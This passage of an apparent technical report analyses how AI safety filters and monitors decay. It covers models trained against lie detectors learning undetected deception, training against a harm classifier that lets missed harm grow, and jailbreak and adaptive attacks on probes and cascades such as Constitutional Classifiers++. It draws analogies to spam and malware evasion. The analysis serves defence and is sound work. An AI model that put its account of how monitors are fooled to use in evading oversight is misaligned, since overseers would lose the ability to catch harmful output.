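At the 68% setting, a weak KL penalty led to about 90% undetected deception, and the rate fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty. At the 91% setting, the strength of the penalty had much less effect. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of trying out the model's own answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic detector settings. These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters that were already trained to be honest, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty.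 More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach it to avoid detection without changing the behaviour that the monitor is meant to catch.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the worked example. The researchers trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Classifiers not used in the training labelled the answers. The researchers tracked both the share of harm that Jev confidently passed and the total amount that it passed this way. If training removes most of the harm that a filter catches but only some of what it misses, the share rises even though the amount falls and users see less harm.

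This is roughly what happened when Jev's probability was the reward. In the main run, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts. This percentage fell in all 11 runs of this kind, significantly in seven, but the share of harmful answers that Jev missed usually grew.

When the researchers converted the same probability to a pass-or-fail reward, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Success on a standard set of harmful requests still fell, from 29% to about 16%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have approved the result. Lee and colleagues found that in 92% of groups of answers, every answer scored the same, so the pass-or-fail reward gave no signal. In the other groups, the signal was very large. Another likely reason is that a pass-or-fail reward, unlike a probability, doesn't score a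 clearly safe answer higher than one that barely passes.

The harm behind these increases may have been mild. The rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and even there only according to one of the two reference classifiers. Two people checked answers from other runs that Jev had confidently passed but a reference classifier had flagged, and only 13% received a final label of harmful. The advice to use probabilities instead of verdicts is easy to follow, but it is based on a few runs with one judge and one small model.

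### Held-out filters and human audits

A held-out filter, one that has no influence on training, can reveal a change that the block rate does not show. In the worked example, suppose a second filter checks the served answers, misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. If its misses were unrelated to those of the first filter, its flags would rise from about 1,440 per million answers before training to 6,390 after. If it instead missed 90% of the harmful answers that had shifted past the first filter, its flags would rise to only about 1,590, which an operator could easily overlook.

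Real filters miss many of the same harmful answers. Of 267 harmful answers in a public test set, Jev confidently passed 30. Llama Guard 3, a freely available guard model, missed 15 of those 30, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of about three. The conclusion can also depend on which classifier is used as the reference. When Lee and colleagues used another guard model, WildGuard, as the reward, the rate of harmful output passing the filter stayed flat according to one held-out classifier. According to the other, it doubled in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%.

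The Qwen3Guard researchers also didn't use their own guard model as a judge in the final evaluation. After the training that rewarded both safety and helpfulness, one outside judge rated 98.1% of answers safe and another rated 86.5% safe. The two had already disagreed before training, at 64.7% and 47.5%, so the gap isn't a sign of evasion. The measured improvement does depend on the judge, since unsafe answers became about 19 times rarer by the first judge's ratings and about four times rarer by the second's.

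A held-out detector can also lose accuracy even when it is not used in training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes for deception fell below chance on unfamiliar material after reinforcement learning that did not use them. In the paper's own tests, probes refitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts still told the two apart almost perfectly, so the remedy there was fresh labelled data. A filter also stops being held out once a developer uses its score to pick the best of several training runs, because that is best-of-n selection again.

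Human readers can check for blind spots that the filters share. Suppose they audit a random sample of 1,000 served answers. If 0.6% of served answers are harmful, the sample would contain six harmful ones on average. If the rate is 0.05%, they would find an average of one in every two audits. An alarm triggered by three or more harmful answers would go off 94% of the time at the higher rate and 1.4% of the time at the lower one. Such an audit is little work for a company with millions of users, and it would have exposed the shift in the worked example.

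Audits are much less useful for very rare or disputed harm. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless answers in a row. People also disagree about what is harmful. Lee and colleagues' two annotators reached an agreement score of only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they never agreed that an answer the filter had confidently passed was harmful. Using stronger models instead of people helped little. Of the ten such answers whose final human label was harmful, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught at most one.

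### Limits on divergence, and ensembles

Limiting how far the model diverges from its starting point is meant to prevent the problems that held-out filters and audits detect. A strong KL penalty did prevent them in the lie-detector experiments. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model from diverging as far but didn't give a better true score at the same divergence, so a developer who already stops at the right point may gain little from it.

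For rare harm, a limit on average divergence has a more basic weakness. In the worked example, 0.95% of answers were harmful and caught at first and 0.05% harmful and missed. After training the figures were 0.4% and 0.6%. If nothing else about the model changed, that shift amounts to a divergence of

0.006 log(0.6/0.05) + 0.004 log(0.4/0.95) ≈ 0.011 nats.

Choosing the better of two answers can use 0.19 nats of the budget. A budget large enough for any useful training would therefore also allow twelve times as much harm to reach users. Gao and colleagues warn more generally that small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter behaviour within a small budget. A separate limit for harmful prompts would be tighter, because the shift makes up more of the model's output on those prompts.

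Ensembles of filters or reward models work to the extent that their members make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging enough rewards removes unbiased errors but leaves shared errors in place. Experimental results are consistent with this. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reported that ensembles of reward models reduce but do not eliminate the exploitation of errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but the model's true accuracy still declined after an initial improvement, while the group's score kept rising.

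Adding judges can even lower the precision of accepted answers if the majority decides. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges, so a majority vote would make an occasional error nearly certain. Precision falls whenever the vote increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones, which happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

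Blocking an answer when at least one filter flags it avoids that problem but produces more false positives. The benefit is also limited because the filters miss some of the same answers. Judging by the 30 answers that Jev missed, adding Llama Guard 3 would halve the number of misses, whereas a filter with independent errors would cut it by nine-tenths.

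## What spam, malware and content moderation show about filter decay

Language model filters are too new for anyone to have measured how their accuracy changes over ten years. Researchers have measured this for malware detectors, and email providers have spent more than two decades fighting people who adapt to their filters. These older cases show how quickly a filter loses accuracy when nobody updates it, and how much of that accuracy retraining restores.

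Natural drift and deliberate evasion can cause the same fall in a filter's accuracy. Drift occurs when the material changes for reasons unrelated to the filter, as when programmers start using new functions. Evasion occurs when people change the material because the filter blocks it.

### Spam

Spammers can get past a filter that scores messages by their words if they add words it associates with legitimate mail. In their 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words that takes. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. Both blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which Lowd and Meek attributed partly to labelling mistakes.

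Some of the simulated spammers had to guess which words would help. Others could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them, which requires an account on the service. The table shows how many words the best method at each level of feedback had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
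| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in the ordinary test, so an operator who compared the two on ordinary accuracy would have chosen it. But it was much easier to beat when attackers had feedback from it, because it gave a few words very large weights. Training it to use smaller weights meant attackers needed 60% to 100% more words to get spam past it, which still left it easier to beat than naive Bayes.

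Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam to filters, because spammers had padded so many messages this way that the filters had learned to treat the padding as a warning sign.

Retraining also restored the filters' accuracy against the word lists that the simulated spammers had found with test messages. Before retraining, the attacks had cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek then applied the attack to the spam in a set of 5,000 recent messages, added the whole set to the training data, and gave it extra weight. The retrained filters blocked almost exactly as much of the altered spam as the original filters had blocked of the unaltered spam. But the test spam drew on the same word lists as the retraining data, so the result shows only that retraining works against a known list. A spammer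 might still find a new one. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can search.

Google's accounts of Gmail suggest that spammers have kept disguising text and that Google has kept adapting its filters. 9to5Google's *Gmail spam detection has received its ‘largest defense upgrades in recent years’* reports that in 2023 Google introduced a new way of reading text to resist such disguises, which improved spam detection by 38%. If that means the share of spam caught rose by 38%, the earlier text classifier caught at most 72% of the spam in the comparison, since a higher starting share would put the new one above 100%.

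*New Built-In Gmail Protections to Combat Malware in Attachments* (Somanchi, 2017) describes how Gmail combines signs of spam with information about the attachment and the sender to catch malware it hasn't seen before. A spammer who finds wording that gets past the text filter still has to get past those other checks. Google's figures cover improvements and don't show how fast an unchanged filter would have declined.

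### Malware, tested in order of time

Malware researchers can measure filter decay because they have large collections of dated files. They can also see roughly what their opponents see, since public scanning services report which of about 70 antivirus products flag a file.

For years, many studies hid the decline by mixing old and new files. If a researcher shuffles three years of apps and splits them at random, the classifier trains on some apps newer than those in the test. It may then recognise malware only because it has already seen a later version. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *TESSERACT*, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware.

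They scored classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware caught). A classifier with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.48 has an F1 of about 0.59. In the shuffled test, DREBIN, a well-known classifier, scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid scored 0.83. When both were trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

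Pendlebury and colleagues set out three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The harmless and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The test must contain a realistic share of malware. MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in a shuffled test in which 90% of the apps were malicious, a share close to the one in its original evaluation.

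They also proposed a single number for performance over time, called area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in month k and the test runs for N months, then

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give an AUT of 0.6, and so do three months at a steady 0.6. The measure therefore makes classifiers easy to compare but hides the shape of the decline, which matters to anyone deciding how often to retrain. DREBIN, for example, beat a deep-learning classifier for the first few months, but the deep-learning classifier had the higher AUT over two years, at 0.64 to DREBIN's 0.58.

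Monthly retraining on all new apps raised DREBIN's AUT to 0.82 and MaMaDroid's to 0.68. Both scores are well above those of the classifiers that were never updated, but below those from the shuffled test. Full retraining required labels for 71,988 apps over two years, or about 99 a day. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 a day by hand. *DRMD* (2025) compares the same estimate with the as many as 10,000 apps submitted to Google's app store each day.

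Labelling only the 10% of apps that each classifier was least certain about gave both classifiers more than nine-tenths of the gain from full retraining. Labelling 1%, or about one app a day, gave DREBIN a little over half of that gain.

Training on a larger share of malware also helped, but it increased false alarms. When malware made up half of the training set instead of a tenth, MaMaDroid missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, and its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53. Its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. An operator can therefore offset part of the apparent decay by accepting more false positives, much like lowering a filter's threshold.

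### Twelve years of decline

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tracks the decline over a longer period, using about a million Android apps dated between 2013 and 2025. The researchers trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a decision-tree method that had the highest F1 score at the start.

| Apps tested | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
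| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2014, held out from training | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The classifier's false positive rate fell even as it missed more malware, so complaints from the makers of harmless apps would have given no warning. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps changed less over the years than malware did.

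The decline was also uneven. Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. On an older collection of apps, LightGBM's F1 fell from 86% to 67% in the first year of drift and then stayed at about 68% for four more years. A filter's performance doesn't decline at a fixed rate, so an operator can't safely base a retraining schedule on one year's decline.

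Using more kinds of evidence slows a classifier's long-term decline but doesn't prevent it. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers information about each app's code, its behaviour when run and the structure of its function calls. With the best combination, LightGBM's F1 was 92.6% at first, 39.7% on apps a few years newer and 47.9% on the newest. With information about the code alone, it was 91.6%, 40.3% and 35.7%. The combination made a large difference only on the newest apps, and even that gain may be overstated, because they report whichever combination did best in each period.

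A malware classifier may lose hardly any accuracy over a few weeks. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a year of files, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. It still caught 94.5% of malware while flagging 1% of harmless files.

### Telling drift from evasion

None of these declines shows how much of the change in malware was a response to detectors. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that malware authors rewrite their programs both to improve them and to avoid detection, so the historical record mixes the two causes.

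Data from Joyce and colleagues partly separate the effect of new malware families from the effect of evasion. They collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product detected at first but that several recognised a month or more later, and 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data. They combined each group with the same harmless files and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The score was 0.90 for the new families and 0.57 for the files that had evaded detection.

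On the full test set the score was 0.997, but malware made up half of that set, and precision falls when malware is rarer. Comparing the two small groups is more informative. The classifier did much better on the new families, even though they were the rarer group, which should have lowered their score. Novelty alone was therefore easier to handle than whatever had got the other files past 70 products. The researchers chose those files because detectors had missed them, not because they knew what the malware writers intended, so some may have got through by luck.

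A 2025 competition measured the two problems on separate tracks. One track tested detectors on apps from later years, and another tested them on malware that an attacker had altered without knowing the detector or its features, according to *DeepTrust* (2025), which describes the winning entry. Wizwand's *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2* lists the results for the altered-malware track. DREBIN caught 77.3% of unaltered malware but only 3.8% of altered malware, while DeepTrust caught 78.3% and 77.7%. DeepTrust flagged harmless apps nearly three times as often as DREBIN, but still flagged less than 1% of them.

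Updating a detector to recognize new malware doesn't necessarily protect it from deliberate evasion. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector designed to keep up with new malware from only a few labels. An attacker with full access to the detector evaded it every time, and one who could see only its scores evaded it 13% of the time. Training on altered files cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, but a detector trained to resist one attack gained no protection from the other.

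Updates can weaken earlier hardening. McFadden and colleagues tested an automated attack that used only the detectors' verdicts, and it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven Android malware detectors. Training the detectors on the results of such attacks cut the success rate to below 17%, even for an attacker with full access. When the researchers then updated the hardened detectors with new samples in the usual way, accuracy on ordinary malware recovered but resistance to evasion declined. An update procedure that also accounted for evasion preserved both. The hardening was also less effective when attackers could modify malware in ways the defender hadn't trained against.

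Quick updates can also make a filter flag harmless content. In *Challenging antivirus against elusive Android malware over time*, Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on commercial antivirus products at five intervals. The products soon began detecting malware hidden inside an ordinary app, but some then flagged the ordinary app even when it contained nothing harmful.

### Coded language in online speech

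People who post on social media usually learn only whether a post stays up. That has been enough for communities to find ways around moderation, although the evidence on how fast they do so is much weaker than for malware.

Gröndahl and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers and found that they did well only on the kind of data they were trained on, so a change of source hurt them even without evasion. Small automatic edits also got past all of them, and training on edited examples only partly fixed this. Classifiers that process text character by character held up better than those that process whole words.

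Users also invent coded words, known as algospeak, for subjects that platforms restrict. These words have to hide the subject from a filter while remaining clear to readers. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this trade-off with seven language models and 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation at five levels of disguise. Heavier disguise lowered detection but made the terms harder to understand.

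The trade-off means that the heaviest disguise may not be the most effective. Suppose a lightly disguised post is detected 80% of the time and understood by 98% of readers, a moderately disguised one is detected 30% of the time and understood by 80%, and a heavily disguised one is detected 5% of the time and understood by 40%. The share of readers who both receive and understand the message is then about 20%, 56% and 38%. A moderator who pushes writers from moderate to heavy disguise therefore reduces the reach of their posts, even though the detection rate alone would suggest that the filter had failed. The experiment doesn't show how quickly people adopt coded words, because it used language models in place of human readers.

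Over longer periods, a community can also shift from words to images and sounds. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how bans on particular terms led users who promote eating disorders to adopt coded spellings, and how images and sounds now carry meanings that a text filter can't detect. Some of these signals come from popular culture and had little connection with eating disorders a few years earlier. Adding new words to a blocklist doesn't catch these signals, so moderators need a filter that can process images and sound, as well as fresh training data.

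### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

Services that generate images often check the written prompt and then the finished picture. Recent tests of particular filters show that both checks miss a great deal, but the tests didn't follow any one filter over time.

*Multimodal Prompt Decoupling Attack on the Safety Filters in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2025) reports that its attack got 92% of attempts past the filters of Midjourney, a commercial image service, in one comparison and 83% in another. A rival method in the same tests also passed often, but many of its images were harmless, so the rate of getting past a filter isn't the rate of producing harmful images. In *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models* (2025), 40.6% of the test prompts passed every text filter the researchers tried, so running all of those filters together would not have stopped them.

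Filters can fail just as badly when nobody is searching for a gap. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) compared unsafe prompts tied to a particular culture with a control group of prompts on five image generators. On average, 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts passed both the prompt filter and the image filter, compared with about 88% of the controls, so the filters stopped the controls about three times as often. The filters had probably never learned to recognise the culture-specific material, so this gap is not a result of drift or evasion. Retraining on blocked attempts wouldn't close it, because these prompts are seldom blocked.

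### How far the comparison holds

Spammers need volume to make money. If a filter stops 95% of a mailing of 10 million messages, half a million still arrive, but the sender's income falls by 95% and may no longer cover the costs. A person who wants one dangerous answer needs to succeed only once, which takes 20 tries on average if the filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. A filter that makes spam unprofitable may therefore offer little protection against someone with a single question.

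Volume also determines how much searching is worthwhile. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for a mailing of 10 million, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protected only 1,000 accounts. Someone with one question can't spread the effort of searching over millions of messages. Retraining hurts the spammer most, because a word list has to keep working for millions of messages. Retraining can't undo a dangerous answer that a user has already received, though it can stop others from reusing the method that produced it.

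An AI provider also sees more failed attempts than a content moderator does. A moderator sees what people post, but not the drafts they discarded or the tests they ran elsewhere. An AI provider receives every failed attempt on its own service, often from the same account and in order. It knows little about the successful attempts, which it most needs to learn from, because a person who has obtained a dangerous answer has no reason to report it. By contrast, Hotmail's users labelled the spam that reached them, and antivirus companies eventually recognise most malware they first missed.

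Disguising a message may also be less of a drawback for chatbot users than for people posting online, who lose readers as their coded posts become more obscure. A chatbot user only needs the generative model to decode the request, and it may do this better than a smaller filter does.

The rate of decline is the least transferable result. Android's functions and the programs that use them change every year, whereas the chemistry of a nerve agent stays the same. Natural drift may therefore be slower for a chemical weapons filter than for a malware detector, and LightGBM's loss of half its F1 score in a decade does not imply that such a filter would lose as much. The filter could also lose accuracy much faster, since a company may replace the model it monitors within months, and the new model may write harmful answers unlike any in the filter's training data.

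The testing method carries over much better. An AI company could keep an unchanged copy of each filter and run it every month on newly collected harmful requests, without letting it block anything. The copy's miss rate would show how fast the material was changing, and the gap between its miss rate and the current filter's would show how much the updates had helped. Because the company can see failed attempts, it could also track requests from people it had never blocked separately from requests that followed a block. A rising miss rate in the first group would suggest natural drift or a bypass method that had become public, while a rise only in the second would suggest that users were adapting to the filter.

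## Classifier designs that make the search harder

Besides updating a filter as attackers adapt to it, operators can build one that takes longer to get past. The best-documented attempt is Constitutional Classifiers++, the second generation of Anthropic's filters, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. It is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it costs far less to run than the first generation.

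### Training from written rules

Both generations learn from a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the content a filter should allow and the content it should block. For chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues allow explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, but forbid acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreaks, then train the filter on them to tell allowed content from forbidden content.

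The list of allowed categories matters as much as the list of forbidden ones. A filter trained only on weapons questions and small talk could learn to block anything about chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues call the allowed categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. They also found that larger filters, and filters trained on more data or more kinds of rewording, generally withstood more attacks.

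### Reading the answer with its request

The first-generation output filter checked each answer without the request, which is sometimes needed to tell what the answer means. "Use twice as much of the second one and keep it cool" could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for a weapon. Attackers learned to exploit this ambiguity. They also found requests that looked harmless to the input filter and became recognisable as harmful only once the model had started to answer.

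An exchange classifier closes much of this gap by reading the request and the answer together. It scores the request first, then scores the request with the answer so far after each new batch of tokens. An attacker can no longer rely on disguising the request and the answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues needed no special training for this, because their existing input filter also worked well on whole exchanges. The change increased the compute used for filtering by 50%, since a larger model now read the answers.

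### A cheap filter that reads everything

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which one filter screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second, larger filter. In their initial cascade, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second filter uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The first filter accounts for 77% of that because it screens every exchange, so any large further saving had to come from that filter.

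The production system therefore uses a linear probe as its first stage. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated. Users don't notice an escalation, so the operator can set the probe's threshold much lower than it could if the probe refused requests itself.

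The low threshold is also necessary for security. The expensive filter never sees what the probe lets through, so an attacker can beat a cascade by fooling the probe alone. Suppose the probe fails to escalate 2% of harmful exchanges and the second stage misses 5% of those it receives. The cascade then misses

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%,

compared with 5% if the second stage read everything. A cascade saves money, but any gain in robustness has to come from the filters inside it.

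### How the probe learns

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. The sum, z, is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means even odds, and 3 means about 20 to 1.

The probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

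Training such a probe is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph.

In one of two changes to the training, Cunningham and colleagues smoothed the score by averaging the logits over a window of 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd word doesn't make the text look harmful. When the system is running, it uses a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number.

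They also gave each position t its own weight in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the smoothed logit, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Take a harmful exchange with 100 positions at −4 followed by 10 at 3. With equal weights, the opening would carry 91% of the total weight. Under this formula it carries less than 1%, so the probe can go on scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula concentrates the penalty on the highest-scoring positions. That suits a system that stops an answer at the first flag.

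The probe did best with both changes and with activations from every layer. In a set of roughly 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier human testing, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against this probe, almost as few as against a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attacks were also fixed, and nobody had designed them to beat the probe.

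### Why different mistakes help

For escalated exchanges, the production system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

If the probe gives 2 and the external classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. An attacker who lowers only one of these scores lowers the final score by about half as much.

If the two filters' errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of a single filter. Averaging therefore removes 5% of the variance when ρ is 0.9 and 35% when ρ is 0.3. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how the filters ranked jailbreak attempts, the probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other. Adding the probe also reduced successful attacks more than adding a second external classifier, which would have taken far more compute to run.

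A test of a different system suggests that this benefit can survive a deliberate attack. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) examined a probe for prompt injections in a small open model. An attack designed with full knowledge of the probe cut the share of injections it caught from 100% to 48%. A separate text classifier caught 60% of the altered injections, close to the 62.5% it caught before they were altered. But the attack targeted only the probe, and an attacker facing a combined score would try to lower both parts.

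### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four systems. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table shows how much computing power the systems use relative to their version of the first-generation design.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Test queries | Found per thousand queries | Relative compute | Traffic refused |
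| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is too large to doubt, although part of it came from newer models and better engineering. The gain in robustness is much less certain. The production system received so few queries that, even if it were exactly as easy to break as the separate filters, it would have had at most one of the 14 jailbreaks about 15% of the time. The same calculation against the cascade gives about 50%, so there is no real evidence from the test that the probe made the system harder to break.

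The evidence is somewhat better for reading requests and answers together. The last three systems all do this, and they had eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries combined. If they were no better than the separate filters, a result this good would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time, though grouping the systems after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The tests also used different models. The separate filters guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Opus 4, and the production system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues believe this made little difference to the comparison of the first two systems, because robustness depends mainly on the filter.

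For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers sample questions with the grading checklists. These changes probably helped the testers. Two other changes could have made the newer systems look better than they were. Anthropic cut the rewards for jailbreaks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them. It also stopped deducting queries from testers' credits, which may have led to more queries per discovery.

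Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the cascade to answer all of the questions in full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort, according to a footnote in the paper. Anthropic wrote in January that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production system. That test involved 198,000 queries, less than a third of the 660,000 that the automated search by Davies and colleagues used against one deployed classifier, so it provides little evidence of how the system would hold up against a search on that scale.

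### The price of strictness

The first system that Sharma and colleagues considered practical to deploy raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The production system has a refusal rate of 0.05% and adds about 1% to the cost, by Anthropic's estimate for Opus 4. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, the first system would wrongly refuse about 3,800 requests, compared with 500 for the production system.

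The new design accounts for only part of the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports. The separate filters in the table refused 0.073% of traffic. The production system's rate was about a third lower than that, but slightly higher than the rate for the exchange classifier or the cascade. The 0.38% figure is also based on only about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations.

Some users, such as chemists, may be refused much more often than the average of one time in 2,000. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions, and the new probe flags more harmless scientific requests than the external filters do.

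### Probes for Gemini

Google has also put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. In the paper's cascade, requests with low probe scores are allowed, those with high scores are blocked, and the rest go to a language model for a decision. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars overlap.

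Long inputs caused the most trouble. A probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of harmful requests that came with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, because the code diluted the signal. A probe that averaged over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest average missed 3%. Training a probe on long texts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had reworded to disguise them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, missed 21%. The researchers called this test set "adaptive red teaming", but the rewording took a single pass, because a more elaborate version that learned from its failures did little better. They say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

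These miss rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the tasks differ. Harmful requests about hacking closely resemble requests made in ordinary security work, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent. When setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues also treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss.

### Attacks aimed at a probe

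Anthropic argues that probes, which read a model's internal activations, are harder to fool than filters that read text, because an attacker can't easily control those activations. Tests on small open models suggest that this advantage depends on whether the attacker can see the activations.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) re-examined a detector that reads a model's activations and whose designers had reported that no attacks succeeded in the relevant settings. Attacks adapted to the detector succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. A rebuilt version reduced the strongest adaptive attack's success rate to 7% and made the attack need 13 times as much computation. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that HiddenDetect, another detector that reads activations, caught almost none of the attacks designed to evade it.

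The same kind of probe can also do well on one model and fail on another. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read the start of an answer. On a Llama model, the probe stopped every attack of two kinds, but 30% succeeded when the search minimised the probe's score. On a Mistral model, a probe trained for one kind of attack detected none of the adapted attacks. A two-probe cascade in *BASIS* (2026) held up better. Adaptive attacks weakened it, especially when they targeted the probe that predicts whether an injection will succeed, but it still gave meaningful protection in tests with 50 attacks per setting.

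Most of these attackers had full access to the model and the probe. Users of Claude or Gemini don't, so the paid testers, who adapted their attacks without that access, are a better guide to how Anthropic's probe performs. A company that adds a probe to a model anyone can download lacks this protection, because attackers can study the model directly.

### Stacks and random choices

Adding more filters seems an obvious way to catch what one of them misses. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, then the share that gets past both is

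p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Two filters that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their misses were unrelated, but 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5.

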